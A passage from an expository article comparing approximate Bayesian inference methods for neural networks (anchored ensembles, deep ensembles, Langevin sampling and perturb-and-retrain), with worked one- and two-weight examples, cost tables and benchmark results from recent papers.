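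For nonlinear models, the samples are biased. According to *On Unifying Randomized Methods For Inverse Problems* (2023), a further step that accepts or rejects each sample can correct this bias but requires more computation. *Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles* (2018) argues that adding noise to the targets is a particular problem for nonlinear models because it creates conflicts among the parameters. *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (2022) objects that the theory typically assumes a linear model, which makes it impractical for deep networks and classification.

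### Moving only the prior

*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) therefore leaves the targets unchanged. In its method, anchored ensembling, weight decay pulls each network's weights towards that network's own randomly drawn anchor instead of zero.

This could be exact if the anchors had the right, wider spread. In the one-weight network with ten observations, w is (22 + a)/11, so anchors with a variance of 11 would give the correct posterior variance of 1/11, a standard deviation of 0.30. But finding the right spread requires knowing how strongly the data constrain each combination of weights, which is infeasible for a large network. Pearce and colleagues draw the anchors from the prior, which has a variance of 1 and in this example gives w a standard deviation of only 0.09.

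Pearce and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian posteriors, this shortcut generally makes the variance too small but gets the mean right. It is exact for parameters that the data don't affect. Such parameters are common in ReLU networks. If a hidden unit is off throughout the training data, its output weight has no effect on the fit but can change predictions elsewhere. The shortcut is also exact for perfectly correlated weights, which can occur when two units switch on between the same two data points. Pearce and colleagues suggest that these two cases explain why anchored ensembles look similar to exact methods in their plots, despite the bias.

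On the Boston housing data, the ensemble's predictions didn't exactly match those of the Gaussian process for infinitely wide ReLU networks. The difference shrank as the networks became wider and more numerous, but some remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

Pearce and colleagues also trained ensembles of five networks on pictures of clothing and counted how often each ensemble gave a class at least 90% probability when shown images of noise. Anchored ensembles did so 0.6% of the time, ensembles with ordinary weight decay 14%, and ensembles without weight decay 4.5%.

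### Networks that differ only in their seeds

A deep ensemble is simpler still. Its networks differ only in their random starting weights, so no noise represents the prior or the observation noise. The two-weight network shows how much this matters, after ten observations:

| Method | Variance of w₁ + w₂ | Variance of w₁ − w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.095 | 2.0 |
| Independent weight noise, learned size | 0.18 | 0.18 |
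| Langevin dynamics, full gradient, ε = 0.01 | 0.101 | 2.0 |
| Gradient noise alone | Set by the learning rate | 0 |
| Perturbed targets and prior centre | 0.095 | 2.0 |
| Perturbed prior centre only | 0.0045 | 2.0 |
| Different seeds, with weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Different seeds, no weight decay | 0 | Same as at the start |

With weight decay, all the networks reach the same solution. Without it, the data determine the sum, but the difference keeps its starting value. If the starting weights come from the prior, the spread of the difference is correct.

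Deep networks have many minima, so their ensembles keep some spread even with weight decay. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes an ensemble as an approximate posterior made of point masses at these minima. Point masses leave out the uncertainty around each minimum. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) adds it back by fitting an approximate posterior around each trained network.

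*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) goes further and calls deep ensembles exact Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data. This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because that prior is a mixture of point masses. In the one-weight network, the prior that best fits the data puts all its probability on 2.2, the average observation. The posterior is then also a point mass at 2.2, so exact inference gives no uncertainty after only ten observations.

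*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) treats ensembles and variational inference as optimisation over probability distributions. It proves that new kinds of ensemble whose members interact during training converge to a well-defined optimum. An ordinary ensemble validly approximates the posterior only in special cases, according to *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which argues that sampling is better than other Bayesian methods for neural networks.

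### Cost and evidence

Redrawn weight noise is still the cheapest of these methods to train and store:

| Method | Training | Storage | Exact for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise of learned size | One run | Two numbers per weight | Independent Gaussian posteriors |
| Langevin dynamics | One run, then the chain | All weights, for each sample | The limit of small steps and long chains |
| Perturb-and-retrain | One run per sample | All weights, for each sample | Linear models with Gaussian noise and prior |

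A network with 11 million weights takes up about 45 megabytes, so storing a thousand samples takes about 45 gigabytes. Weight noise needs about 90 megabytes of storage for any number of draws. All the methods need one forward pass per sample at prediction time. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions from recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as those from an ordinary network. Training with weight noise can also take a lot of memory, which grows with the number of draws used at once in each step. In *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026) deal with this by dividing the draws among several processors.

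Sampling has become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer report that once each chain starts from a trained network, sampling takes about as long as the training did, where it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) found that sampling needed only 25% more compute than training a deep ensemble in one benchmark. It also found that sampling gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than mean-field inference.

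Because the chains start from trained ensembles, a fair test has to let the ensemble use the extra compute too. Sommer and Rügamer ran such a test with a small network that predicts the noise from aircraft wings. An ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain of 1,000 samples, and took longer to run than the chain.

Sampling also helps in larger networks, but less than in small ones. Sommer, Diao and colleagues compared their sampler with a deep ensemble and with a version of Langevin dynamics that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size to reach new solutions. The log scores are computed from the average of the samples' probabilities, and values closer to zero are again better.

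| Method | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) | Log score | Vision transformer on Imagenette: accuracy (%) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 89.95 | −0.303 | 76.88 | −0.986 |
| Langevin, cyclical steps | 91.40 | −0.258 | 76.38 | −0.782 |
| Their sampler | 91.35 | −0.260 | 77.32 | −0.771 |

The older Langevin method did just as well as the new sampler on CIFAR-10. The new sampler is easier to tune. On a small language model, it improved on the starting networks at every step size tried, while a competing sampler failed badly when the step size was wrong. But the new sampler fails on large networks without a rule that rejects unusually large numerical errors. This rule isn't the standard accept-or-reject correction, so it doesn't guarantee that the sampler draws from the right distribution.

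Sommer and Rügamer cite an experiment that sampled only 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a Llama 3 language model. The score for recognising unfamiliar text, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.80 to 0.95. The loss on English text got slightly worse, from 4.20 to 4.40.

These experiments measure the quality of predictions, not how well the samples cover the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks with a realistic amount of computation, and that standard Markov chain diagnostics can be misleading for these networks.
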